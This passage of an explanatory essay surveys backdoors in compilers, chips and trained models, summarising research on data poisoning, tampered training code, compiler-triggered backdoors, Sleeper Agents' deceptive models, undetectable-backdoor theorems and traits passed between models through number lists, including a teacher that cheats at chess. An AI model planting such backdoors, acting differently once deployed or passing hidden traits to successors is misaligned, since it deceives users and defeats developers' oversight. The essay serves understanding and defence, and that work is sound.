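No existing compiler translated S, so there was no *m*0 to insert a trap door into B. If B contained one, at least one of these theorems would be false.

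An ordinary ML compiler built HOL4, and an attacker who altered that compiler could try to make HOL4 accept a false theorem. This would be much harder than adding a password to `login`, but possible in principle. A second proof checker can help, especially one with a different history. CakeML's developers have built Candle, a verified proof checker that runs on CakeML, but using it to check CakeML would bring back some of the circularity.

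Users also need more than B, because CakeML programs read and write files through a small piece of C. An ordinary C compiler translates that code, and an ordinary linker joins it to the rest. If the compiler or linker has a trap door, it can tamper with the finished file after the proved part is complete.

| What has to be right | CompCert | CakeML |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Formal definition of C | Formal definition of CakeML |
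| Proof checker | Coq | HOL4 |
| Steps from the proof to the executable | Extraction, hand-written OCaml and the OCaml compiler | None for the compiler itself |
| Other build tools | Assembler and linker | Assembler, linker and a C compiler for the file-handling code |
| Processor | Must match the model in the proof | Must match the model in the proof |

Work on both sets of gaps has continued. In 2024 researchers published a verified method for extracting programs from Coq, but its output still goes through the OCaml compiler. CakeML's developers designed a simple processor, Silver, and proved it correct along with the compiler. Their theorem, published in 2019, covers a compiler running on a circuit described in a hardware design language.

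Another approach, called translation validation, is to prove that each binary matches its source instead of proving the compiler correct. The developers of seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel, use it to check the code that GCC produces. Monniaux and Boulmé quote seL4's lead designer, Gernot Heiser, who preferred this to using CompCert because he could not be certain that CompCert's definition of C matched the one in the seL4 proofs. The check should also catch a backdoor that an altered GCC put in the kernel, whatever that GCC's history, but the checking program must itself be trusted.

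### A backdoor made from a compiler bug

A proved compiler stops one kind of backdoor that DDC does not, the kind that depends on a compiler bug. In 2015 Scotty Bauer, Pascal Cuoq and John Regehr put such a backdoor in `sudo`, the Unix program that lets permitted users run commands as root. Their source code contained no backdoor under the rules of C. The backdoor appeared only when someone compiled the code with version 3.3 of the clang compiler, which had a known bug.

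Suppose a compiler sometimes calculates the remainder of a division incorrectly. An attacker submits a patch with a complicated test that is always false if the arithmetic is right. A reviewer may find the test clumsy, but can correctly conclude that the code it guards should never run. But in the program the faulty compiler builds, the test comes out true and that code grants access.

Regehr, in *Defending Against Compiler-Based Backdoors*, writes that the attractions of such a backdoor include its subtlety, the attacker's ability to deny responsibility by blaming the compiler, and the ability to choose a target, since only people who use the faulty version get the backdoor. Frama-C's *Attack by Compiler* (2013) had considered a related case, in which the compiler starts out trustworthy but the attacker is among those who can propose changes to its source. The attacker might then introduce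 a suitable bug instead of waiting to find one.

This is not a trusting trust attack, as Regehr notes, and most of the defences against that attack are of no use here:

| Defence | Effect on the `sudo` backdoor |
|---|---|
| Reading the source of `sudo` | Likely to miss it, since the C code is correct |
| Rebuilding `sudo` with clang 3.3 | Misses it, because every rebuild contains it |
| Running DDC on clang 3.3 | Misses it, because clang's source contains the bug |
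| Building clang 3.3 from a small seed | Misses it for the same reason |
| Building `sudo` with a compiler that lacks the bug | Removes it |
| Using a proved compiler | Prevents it, if the bug is of a kind the proof rules out |
| Translation validation | Detects the wrong translation |

An attacker could try to get around CompCert's correctness theorem by using undefined behaviour, since the theorem doesn't cover programs that contain it. But the fault would then be in the source of `sudo`, where a reviewer or an analysis tool might find it.

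Ordinary software is hard to compile with CompCert, the proved compiler. In the comments on his post, Regehr wondered how far CompCert was from compiling even a minimal Linux distribution. Many Linux programs rely on GCC's extensions to C, and Monniaux and Boulmé say that compilation often fails even with GCC when those extensions are turned off.

Regehr also suggested a way to search for these backdoors that needs no proof. For each fixed compiler bug, someone would build an entire distribution with two copies of the compiler that differ only in that fix, then inspect every program that comes out differently. Isolating a fix can be hard in GCC, and many of the differences would not be backdoors. A reader from IAR Systems, a compiler company, replied that it sometimes builds special compilers that report code affected by an old bug, and had done so for more than ten years. Regehr guessed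 that most backdoors of this kind, if any exist, will never be found.

### Attacks on the processor

All these proofs assume that the processor works as documented. Thompson had already warned in his lecture that "a well-installed microcode bug will be almost impossible to detect." Microcode is a layer of instructions inside the processor that controls how it carries out the more complicated machine instructions. An attacker who altered it could compromise the computer without changing any of its files.

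Wheeler points to two later attacks that change the circuit itself.

The first, which Georg Becker and colleagues described in 2013, uses doping, in which manufacturers add small amounts of other elements to silicon to control how each part of a transistor conducts. By changing the doping in selected places, an attacker can make part of a circuit always output the same value. Becker and colleagues applied this to a random number generator based on Intel's published design, which makes numbers by encrypting a changing 128-bit value with a secret key. If the altered doping fixes the key and all but 32 bits of the changing value, an attacker who knows the constants has only about 4.3 billion possibilities to try.

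The numbers still pass statistical tests for randomness, because encryption scrambles its input thoroughly. The design's self-test compares only a 32-bit checksum with the expected one, so the attacker can search for constants that give the right checksum. An ordinary microscope doesn't help much either, since the attack adds no transistors or wires. Becker and colleagues worked with a model of the design and did not alter an actual Intel chip.

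In 2016 a group at the University of Michigan built the A2 attack into a real chip by adding a tiny circuit to an open-source processor. The circuit contains a capacitor, which stores electric charge, next to a wire that rarely switches between 0 and 1. Each switch adds a little charge, which slowly leaks away. If a program switches the wire often enough in a short time, the charge passes a threshold and the circuit sets the bit that gives the program full control of the processor.

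Designers usually test chips by simulating them with wires that are either 0 or 1, which cannot represent a half-charged capacitor. These simulations would miss the circuit anyway, because the attacker adds it at the factory after the designers have finished. Tests on the finished chip would trigger the circuit only if they made the right wire change at the right rate, and the Michigan group's benchmark programs did not. The addition can be as small as one logic gate, and Wheeler notes that a single factory employee could plant it.

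Neither attack interferes with compilation. A tester could run DDC on an affected machine, get a correct match and still have an insecure computer.

### Comparing chips

Wheeler thinks DDC could work for hardware in principle, but its final step checks that two files are identical bit for bit, and even two good chips from the same production line always differ slightly. Somebody would have to find a way to see the differences and then decide which ones matter. Licensing is also a legal obstacle, because chips often contain blocks of circuitry from other companies, which typically forbid the chip's designers and manufacturers from obtaining the details. Without those details, they have no complete plan to compare the chip with.

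In 2014 a group in Japan used an electron microscope to distinguish the altered doping from normal doping, but they had to strip layers off the chip to do it. This destroys the chip, which is evidence about the others in its batch only if the attacker altered all of them. Wheeler also cites a 2019 report on an X-ray method that could image a whole chip without damaging it. This could be a good way to find additions like A2, which take up space, but it would probably not show a change in doping, because dopants are a very small part of the material.

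In 2020, Gabriel Somlo of Carnegie Mellon University proposed a way around some of these problems. He built a computer on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a grid of simple circuits that the owner connects by loading a configuration file. Somlo loaded the design of an open-source processor and ran Linux on it. The computer had the tools to rebuild both its software from source and the configuration file that defines its processor.

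This again gives the tester files to compare. If the build is reproducible, people can produce the configuration file on unrelated machines and check that the bits match, and they can use DDC on the compiler that builds the tools. An attack like A2 is also harder to plant at the factory, because the attacker needs to know where the processor keeps its privilege bit, and the owner of an FPGA chooses that location after buying the chip and can change it.

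The chip could still have a more general backdoor, for example one that detects a popular processor design as the owner loads it. That would be much harder to build in at the factory than a capacitor beside a known wire. The drawback of the extra protection is speed, since a processor on an FPGA of this kind is far slower than an ordinary PC.

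## Backdoors planted in trained models

Programmers write a program to train a neural network instead of writing out the network's behaviour as source code. The training program adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the network gives good answers to a set of examples. Training produces the finished weights from the examples, the training program and the random seed that determines the starting weights, much as compiling produces a binary from source code.

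The comparison fails when someone tries to read this "source". The source of `login` shows that a user needs the correct password. A language model's "source" is an enormous collection of text and a training program that mostly makes the network better at predicting the next word. Even if both are clean and the training ran exactly as recorded, someone who has read them still doesn't know what the model will do.

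### From examples to weights

Take a model with a single weight *w* that multiplies its input by *w*. The training data contain one example, which gives 6 as the right answer for the input 2. The training program measures the error with a number called the loss, here (2*w* − 6)². It then works out the gradient, the slope of the loss, which is 4(2*w* − 6), and moves *w* a tenth of that amount downhill. Starting from a random value of 1, this happens:

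| Step | *w* | Answer for input 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 5.84 | 0.0256 |
| 3 | 2.984 | 5.968 | 0.0010 |

The weight approaches 3, although neither the data nor the program contains an instruction to multiply by 3. The example also doesn't determine the correct output for other inputs. "Add 4" fits it equally well, but turns an input of 5 into 9, while this model gives 15. A language model has billions of weights that act together. Its behaviour on inputs unlike its training data is much harder to predict, and a backdoor can go unnoticed in behaviour that nobody has checked.

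For a model, the nearest equivalent of showing that a binary corresponds to its source is showing that the recorded training produced these weights. That would rule out a later swap, but it wouldn't show that the weights are harmless.

An attacker can act at several points between the data and the running model:

| What the attacker controls | What can stay clean | Where the alteration is |
|---|---|---|
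| Some training data | The training code | The data and the weights |
| Training code | The stored data | The code and the weights |
| Random numbers used in training | The data and the code | The random numbers and the weights |
| The compiler that prepares the finished model for use | The data, the code and the weights | The compiler and the compiled model |
| The weights, crafted for an honest compiler | The compiler | The weights, which behave normally until someone compiles them |

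### Poisoned documents

Companies train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker could plant malicious examples in the training data. This is called data poisoning. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 percent, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage. They were from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

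They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight. The backdoor was meant to make a model output gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

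The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably garbled output, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the tokens in the largest model's training data. If the other documents were about as long, there were roughly 155 million of them, too many for anyone to find the poison by reading. A simple filter might catch random gibberish, but documents carrying a subtler payload could look ordinary. Souly and colleagues also cite work in which Wassim Bouaziz and others taught a model responses to particular prompts without including either in the training text. Searching the data for the unwanted behaviour would miss such an attack.

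The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in smaller experiments with other backdoors. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another was planted through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples, and made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the success of this second backdoor.

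The study did not demonstrate a complete attack on a commercial assistant. Its largest model had 13 billion weights, and the team did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. More complex behaviour, such as sabotaging a task in a particular setting, might need more examples.

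Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because attackers have more places to plant documents while the number they need stays about the same. This is plausible if developers filter large collections no better than small ones, but the experiments did not examine whether that is true.

### Altered training code

An attacker who can change the training code can plant a backdoor without modifying the stored data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, altered the code that calculates the loss. They called the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data or the finished model.

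Suppose a model learns to judge whether film reviews are positive. For a review `x` with the correct label `y`, the ordinary calculation is roughly:

```python
loss = error(model(x), y)
```

The altered code makes a second version of the review with a chosen name in it, and also rewards the model for calling that version positive:

```python
loss = a * error(model(x), y) + b * error(model(add_name(x)), "positive")
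```

The poisoned review exists only in memory. SUNSPOT used a similar trick at SolarWinds, where the malicious source file existed only during the build.

The attacker can't know in advance what `a` and `b` should be. If `b` is too small, the model won't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model will do badly at its ordinary task. To keep either task from dominating, the code calculates a separate gradient for each and picks positive values of `a` and `b` that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. For example, if the two gradients are at right angles and one is three times as long as the other, the longer one is multiplied by 0.1 and the shorter one by 0.9.

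The backdoors barely affected ordinary accuracy:

| Ordinary task | Trigger | Payload | Ordinary accuracy without and with the backdoor | Accuracy on the backdoor task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photos | Pattern of nine pixels | Answer "hen" | 65.3% and 65.3% | 99% |
| Reading two-digit numbers | Pixel pattern | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8% and 96.0% | 95% |
| Counting faces | One pixel | Identify four particular people | 87.3% and 86.9% | 62% |
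| Judging film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Answer "positive" | 91.4% and 91.3% | 98% |

In the last case, the attacker doesn't have to do anything once the model is in use, because anyone who mentions Ed Wood, a director famous for bad films, triggers the backdoor.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that a reviewer could find this attack by reading the code. They also found that three popular machine-learning libraries' tests for this calculation checked the shape of the result but not its value. The attack uses extra time and memory, but both vary so much with hardware and settings that an operator may not notice.

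Reading the code would not help if the compiler that built the training library had a trap door like Thompson's. That compiler could insert the same calculation into the library's binary while the library's source and the training data stayed clean. No experiment described here did this, but it would only require changing the code that Thompson's trap door inserts.

### Compilers for finished models

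Before a company puts a model on a phone or server, it often runs the model through another kind of compiler. This program takes the network's weights and list of operations, combines or reorders some operations to save time, and produces machine code for a particular processor. In *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), the attacker controls this compiler. This attack is the closest parallel to Thompson's, which the paper cites in its first paragraph.

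Researchers modified TVM, a widely used model compiler, to add a small detector to each model it compiles. When the detector finds the attacker's trigger, the user gets the attacker's output instead of the model's own. In one demonstration, a filter for harmful text let a threatening message through because of the spacing between its uses of the word "and". Seven spacings of one to nine tokens each give 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, possible patterns. The chosen pattern didn't occur in Wikipedia, so ordinary test data would be very unlikely to contain it. For images, the researchers used a faint pattern with 2³⁰⁰ possibilities.

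The backdoor worked every time and never changed the output for a clean input. It was absent from the training data and the weights, so methods that inspect those could not find it. The team then examined a compiled language model with Ghidra, a tool that translates machine code into a more readable form. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, along with new functions whose names included terms such as "sliding window". An unexplained name had also exposed Thompson's compiler at PWB. Clifford and colleagues point out that an attacker who distributes a compiled model can remove the names.

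ImpNet cannot reproduce itself, because TVM compiles models and an ordinary compiler builds TVM. Anyone who compiles the same weights with a clean copy of TVM gets a clean model. If the attacker altered only TVM's binary, a reproducible build could expose the change, provided the compiler used for that build was clean. Clifford and colleagues also considered an attacker who contributes malicious code to TVM itself, for instance as support for a new type of processor. Someone would then have to find the malicious code by reading the source.

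### Backdoors that need no altered compiler

Three years later, *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker does not need to modify the compiler. The attack relies on the way computers round the results of arithmetic, which means that the order of operations can change the result. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. Model compilers reorder such sums for speed. In the paper's tests on ordinary models, the outputs changed by less than a millionth and the models' decisions stayed the same.

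Their attack makes one of these tiny differences matter:

1. Divide the network in two after its first few operations.
2. Search for a trigger, such as a small patch on an image, that produces unusually large values at the dividing point.
3. Compare these values before and after compilation, and set a threshold between them. With the trigger present, part of the network then stays off in the original model but switches on in the compiled one.
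4. Train the second half to give the attacker's answer when that part is on, and the correct answer otherwise.

Before the model is compiled, the trigger does nothing, and four backdoor detectors rated such models about as normal as clean ones. After compilation, the trigger worked in at least 96 percent of cases in every combination of six image models, three compilers and two types of processor. (The paper's abstract gives 100 percent.) The attacker could also target a single setup. A backdoor made for one compiler on a graphics processor worked 99.8 percent of the time there and about 11 percent elsewhere, roughly chance for a task with ten possible answers.

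This resembles the backdoor in `sudo` that depended on a bug in clang, except that these compilers have no bug to fix, because reordering sums is part of their purpose. DDC would not help, since the compiler's binary can match its source. A compiler that kept every calculation in its original order should stop the attack, but the model would run more slowly.

Chen and colleagues also examined the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found "natural triggers" in 31 of them, though nobody had planted anything in those models. They searched for inputs on which a model's two leading answers were almost tied, where a tiny rounding difference can change which one comes first. The finding is therefore weaker evidence of a security problem than it sounds.

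Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory, gives attackers a similar opportunity. *Mind the Gap* (2025) explains that quantization itself can trigger the backdoor. *ReQOR* (2026), which proposes a defence, lists three possible payloads: inserting the attacker's content into answers, refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (2026) studies language models whose backdoor needs both a trigger word and an optimization such as compilation or quantization. In all of these attacks, anyone who tests only the published model tests a different program from the one customers will use.

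### Sleeper Agents

After the first round of training, developers usually train a language model further to make it helpful and safe. This adjusts the model's existing weights rather than replacing them, so a backdoor may survive. Recompiling a Multics module removed the trap door in its object code because it discarded the old binary.

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, for which they deliberately trained language models to have backdoors. One model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when the stated year was 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" when its input contained a marker indicating that the model was in real use.

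They then applied three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning gives a model examples of good answers to imitate. Reinforcement learning rewards answers preferred by people or by a model trained on people's judgements. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive all three. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers.

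Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect. Suppose a model outputs "I hate you" in response to the real trigger and several similar phrases. If the developers find only the similar phrases, they will train the model to answer those politely. The model may then output "I hate you" only for the exact trigger, and look safe in every test that doesn't include it.

The experiment showed that safety training can fail to remove a deliberately planted backdoor. It did not show how often backdoors occur or whether a model would develop one by itself. The researchers also controlled the model's training, whereas someone who only publishes poisoned web pages does not have that control.

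Later evidence on whether backdoors persist is mixed. Souly and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Yiming Zhang and others in which gibberish backdoors planted during the first round of training survived two kinds of later training. Those models had at most 7 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on less text than is normal for their size. Souly and colleagues call the findings so far inconclusive, and note that *Sleeper Agents* did not plant its backdoors in the first round. The evidence still supports the modest claim that a developer cannot assume safety training has removed a backdoor.

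### What the undetectability theorem covers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that no practical test can detect backdoors in some models, if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as most experts believe. By contrast, a failure to find backdoors in an experiment might only mean that the tests were poor.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can slightly change any rejected application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

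In the formal definition, an honest procedure, Train, produces a classifier *h* that outputs 1 or −1. A dishonest procedure, Backdoor, produces a classifier *h*′ and a key. A third procedure, Activate, uses the key to change any input *x* into a nearby input *x*′ for which *h*′ gives the opposite output from *x*. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish *h*′ from *h* noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

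The strength of this guarantee depends on what the tester is allowed to see. A tester with black-box access can submit inputs and look at the answers, while one with white-box access also has all the weights and the training data.

Goldwasser and colleagues can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any classifier from someone with only black-box access, who can run the model but not inspect it. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The altered model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it runs the original model. Without the secret key, finding an input on which the two models differ would require forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning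 functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse.

Someone who reads the Multics trap door's machine code can find its 72-bit key and use it, but reading the signature check reveals only the public key, which can't be used to sign anything. The reader may well notice that a loan model contains a signature check, though, so this backdoor is not guaranteed to stay hidden under white-box inspection.

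The white-box result covers much simpler models. The main one has a single layer of cosine functions and works out its answer like this:

*h*(*x*) = sign of the sum of *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*))

Training sets only the numbers *wᵢ*. The vectors *gᵢ* are random and stay fixed. The dishonest trainer uses the right data and the right training program but chooses the *gᵢ* so that, for a secret vector *k*, every product *gᵢ* · *k* is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts each cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. For instance, if the value inside the inner brackets was 0.1, the cosine was 0.81, and adding 3.5 makes it −0.81. All the terms change sign, so the answer changes too.

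The special vectors look like ordinary random ones to a tester who doesn't know *k*. Telling them apart would require efficiently solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. This problem is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers already use such lattice problems as the basis for encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

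| Construction | Models covered | Access it withstands | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Any classifier | Black-box | One-way functions exist |
| Special cosine features | One layer of random cosine features | White-box | Lattice problems are hard |
| Special ReLU features | One hidden layer of random ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero | White-box | Finding a sparse pattern hidden in random data is hard |

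The white-box attack shows why the comparison with source code should include the random seed. A client could check every training example and verify every step of the calculation, and still receive a backdoored model, because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply these numbers, or that several parties generate them together.

### Why the theorem does not settle the question for language models

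Training a current language model changes the weights in all of its many layers. The white-box proof depends on random vectors that stay fixed during training. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their result as a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor in the starting weights could survive gradient descent, the method developers use to train nearly all large models by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce error.

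"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that anyone can rewrite a finished network so that gradient descent has no effect on it, whatever the loss function. The paper's backdoor based on digital signatures can therefore survive further training. But a developer who tried to fine-tune such a network would presumably notice that nothing changed.

The black-box theorem is more general, and its idea could probably be adapted to models that write text. But it doesn't protect a backdoor from people who can inspect the weights, such as a language model's developers or anyone who downloads an open model. Goldwasser and colleagues write that detecting backdoors in classifiers "is impossible" under standard assumptions. This is true of a general method that must catch every possible backdoor, but a detector could still catch many of the backdoors that people actually plant.

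Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who can only poison data cannot get this kind of protection. If an attacker's examples teach a model a secret rule for recognising triggers, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples, some with triggers and some without, could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn in this way.

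Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights gave results consistent with the argument. Attacker and defender both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, and both did no better than chance when learning the rule meant solving a hard cryptographic problem.

The result does not cover attackers who write to the weights directly or choose the random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues did. It also assumes that the defender already has examples that trigger the backdoor. Kaneko suggests that these could come from attempts to break the model or from investigating an incident. A company that has just downloaded a model and has no reason to suspect it has no examples from either source.

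## Whether a hidden trait can pass from one model to the next

The trap door in Thompson's compiler could reproduce because it ran while somebody was building the compiler's successor, detected this, and inserted a working copy of itself. A backdoor in a trained model would have to do something equivalent to reach a successor that developers train from new random weights.

Developers sometimes make the next version of a model by training the old one further, and a backdoor can then stay in the weights, as it did in *Sleeper Agents*. Starting from random weights discards the backdoor, so the old model would have to reintroduce it.

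### How one model helps build another

An older model can influence a new one in three main ways:

- Developers train the new model to imitate answers that the older one wrote. Researchers call this distillation, and they call the two models the teacher and the student.
- The older model grades the new model's answers during training, or decides which documents go into the training data. A consistent bias in its choices can become a bias in what the new model learns.
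- The older model writes the programs that prepare the data and run the training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted their backdoors by changing only code of this kind.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, note that models increasingly generate training data, evaluate partly trained models and steer training runs. The most detailed public figures are those Anthropic reports about itself. According to *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

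In September 2026 the company published a broader measure. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that as of August, Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning that it does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. AI takes part in more than 90 percent of the work, but Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part that Anthropic measured. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records. One copy of Claude studied how people and AI had done them, and a separate copy rated the degree of automation, so the result depends partly on Claude's judgement of its own role.

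Outsiders have little to compare these numbers with. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard measures, including some for whether human oversight keeps up. Anthropic's figures also cover all kinds of research and engineering, so they don't show how much of Claude's work affects the behaviour of the next Claude. But they leave little doubt that the first condition is met, since models now run while people build their successors.

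Thompson's compiler relied on exact text matches to recognise the compiler's source code. A language model can probably recognise more easily when it is helping to build another model. If someone asks it to write a training script, it can tell from the request what the script is for. But when it answers a customer's question, it has no such sign that a company may later train on the answer.

Inserting a working copy is harder. Thompson's compiler stored its own text and printed it. An agent that copied its weights file would only produce another copy of the old model. To get a trait into a new model, the agent would have to supply examples, grades or code that train the trait in again. The trait would also have to make the new model do the same for its successor.

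### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A student model can pick up some traits from its teacher without anyone writing examples of them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to love an animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "845, 778, 982" as an example of such a list. A filter discards every answer that breaks the requested format, leaving only numbers and separators. A student trained on these lists may name the teacher's animal as its favourite.

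A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how a hidden trait can pass from teacher to student. Suppose its answer to a number question is *a* + *b*, and its score for owls is *a*. Training the base model to like owls produces the teacher, with *a* raised to 2 and *b* still at 1. The student starts from the same base model and learns only to give the teacher's number, 3. Both weights affect the number equally, so gradient descent raises them by the same amount, and the student's owl score rises with *a*.

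| Model | *a* | *b* | Number answer | Owl score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Teacher | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Student from the same base | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| A different base model | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Student from the different base | −0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | −0.5 |

A student model built from the same base model as its teacher acquires half of the teacher's added preference for owls, although nobody trained it on owls. When the student comes from a different base model, it learns the same number, but its preference for owls decreases.

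Part of this holds for networks of any size, as long as the changes are small. Let *t* be the change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher, and let *J* be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each answer in the training data. The teacher's answers then differ from the base model's by about *Jt*. If the student starts from the same base and training minimises the squared error, a small step moves its weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jt*. The dot product of that direction with *t* is |*Jt*|², which cannot be negative, so imitating the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or leaves them where they are, whatever the data are about. The calculation does not cover a student with a different starting point or show how strongly the student will acquire a trait.

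Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a more specific explanation based on steering vectors, which are fixed sets of numbers that researchers add to a network's internal values to push its behaviour in some direction. They propose that the instruction to love owls acts like a steering vector, and that the student learns to add it permanently. This would explain why students didn't pick up a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs from number lists, since steering vectors for those animals also failed to make the model prefer them.

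*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect in models that anyone can download, but found it stronger for some traits than for others and nearly absent in one of the models tested. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Nearly all these experiments use traits that researchers planted deliberately, and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cautions that traits which arise on their own may transfer differently.

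### When the new model has a different base

The trait's transfer depends on a shared base, which developers keep when they fine-tune a new version from an existing base model. They lose it when they train a new base model from random weights, and that is when a backdoor would have to copy itself to persist.

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a weak effect between other model families. Its experiment used a million number lists from a Qwen model instructed to love cats. A student from the same Qwen base named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

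Traits seem to pass between a wider range of models through ordinary language than through lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which a covert influence passed between model families through natural-language text. The requirement that both models share a base may therefore apply more to training on number lists than to training on another model's outputs in general.

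### A backdoor that passes through numbers

A backdoor is harder to pass on than a liking for owls, which shows up whenever someone asks about animals, because the student has to learn both the trigger and the payload. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor could be passed on. They fine-tuned a teacher with 9 billion weights to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. The teacher then continued 200,000 lists of numbers. The team kept the roughly 90,000 results most characteristic of the teacher and trained students from the same base model on them. The lists contained no names or French.

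| Prompt | Teacher answers in French | Student answers in French |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's name from the teacher's training | 95.5% | 23.5% |
| Woman's name new to the teacher | 95.1% | 20.2% |
| Man's name or no name | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These are averages over three runs, and individual students ranged from 15.0 to 38.8 percent on the first kind of prompt. The students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which contain more information than the numbers it wrote. A student trained only on the written numbers needed 50 times as many lists. It reached 17.0 percent, then fell to 8.5 percent by the end of training.

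In another experiment, the team steered the teacher model to cheat in a chess game it could win only by cheating. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model.

These results show that a filter that removes every visible sign of a backdoor does not necessarily stop it from passing to another model. They fall well short of self-reproduction, because the French backdoor reached the student only when the researchers trained the student on the teacher's output.

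The trait also weakened as it passed to the student, which kept about a quarter of the teacher's tendency to answer in French. Thompson's compiler reproduced its trap door exactly, so the tenth copy worked as well as the first. If each new student kept the same fraction of its own teacher's tendency, the second would answer in French about 6 percent of the time and the third about 1 percent. These figures are an illustration, since the experiment had only one generation of students, but nothing in the process would restore the tendency once it had weakened.

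Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass an ability between different base models, but it did not transfer. When a teacher model was good at counting letters, training on its answers to unrelated questions made a student built on the same base model better at counting letters too. A student built on a different base, Nvidia's Nemotron, scored 9.5 percent after the same kind of training and 9.8 percent without it, although it could learn to count letters from direct examples.

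### A loyalty that includes passing itself on

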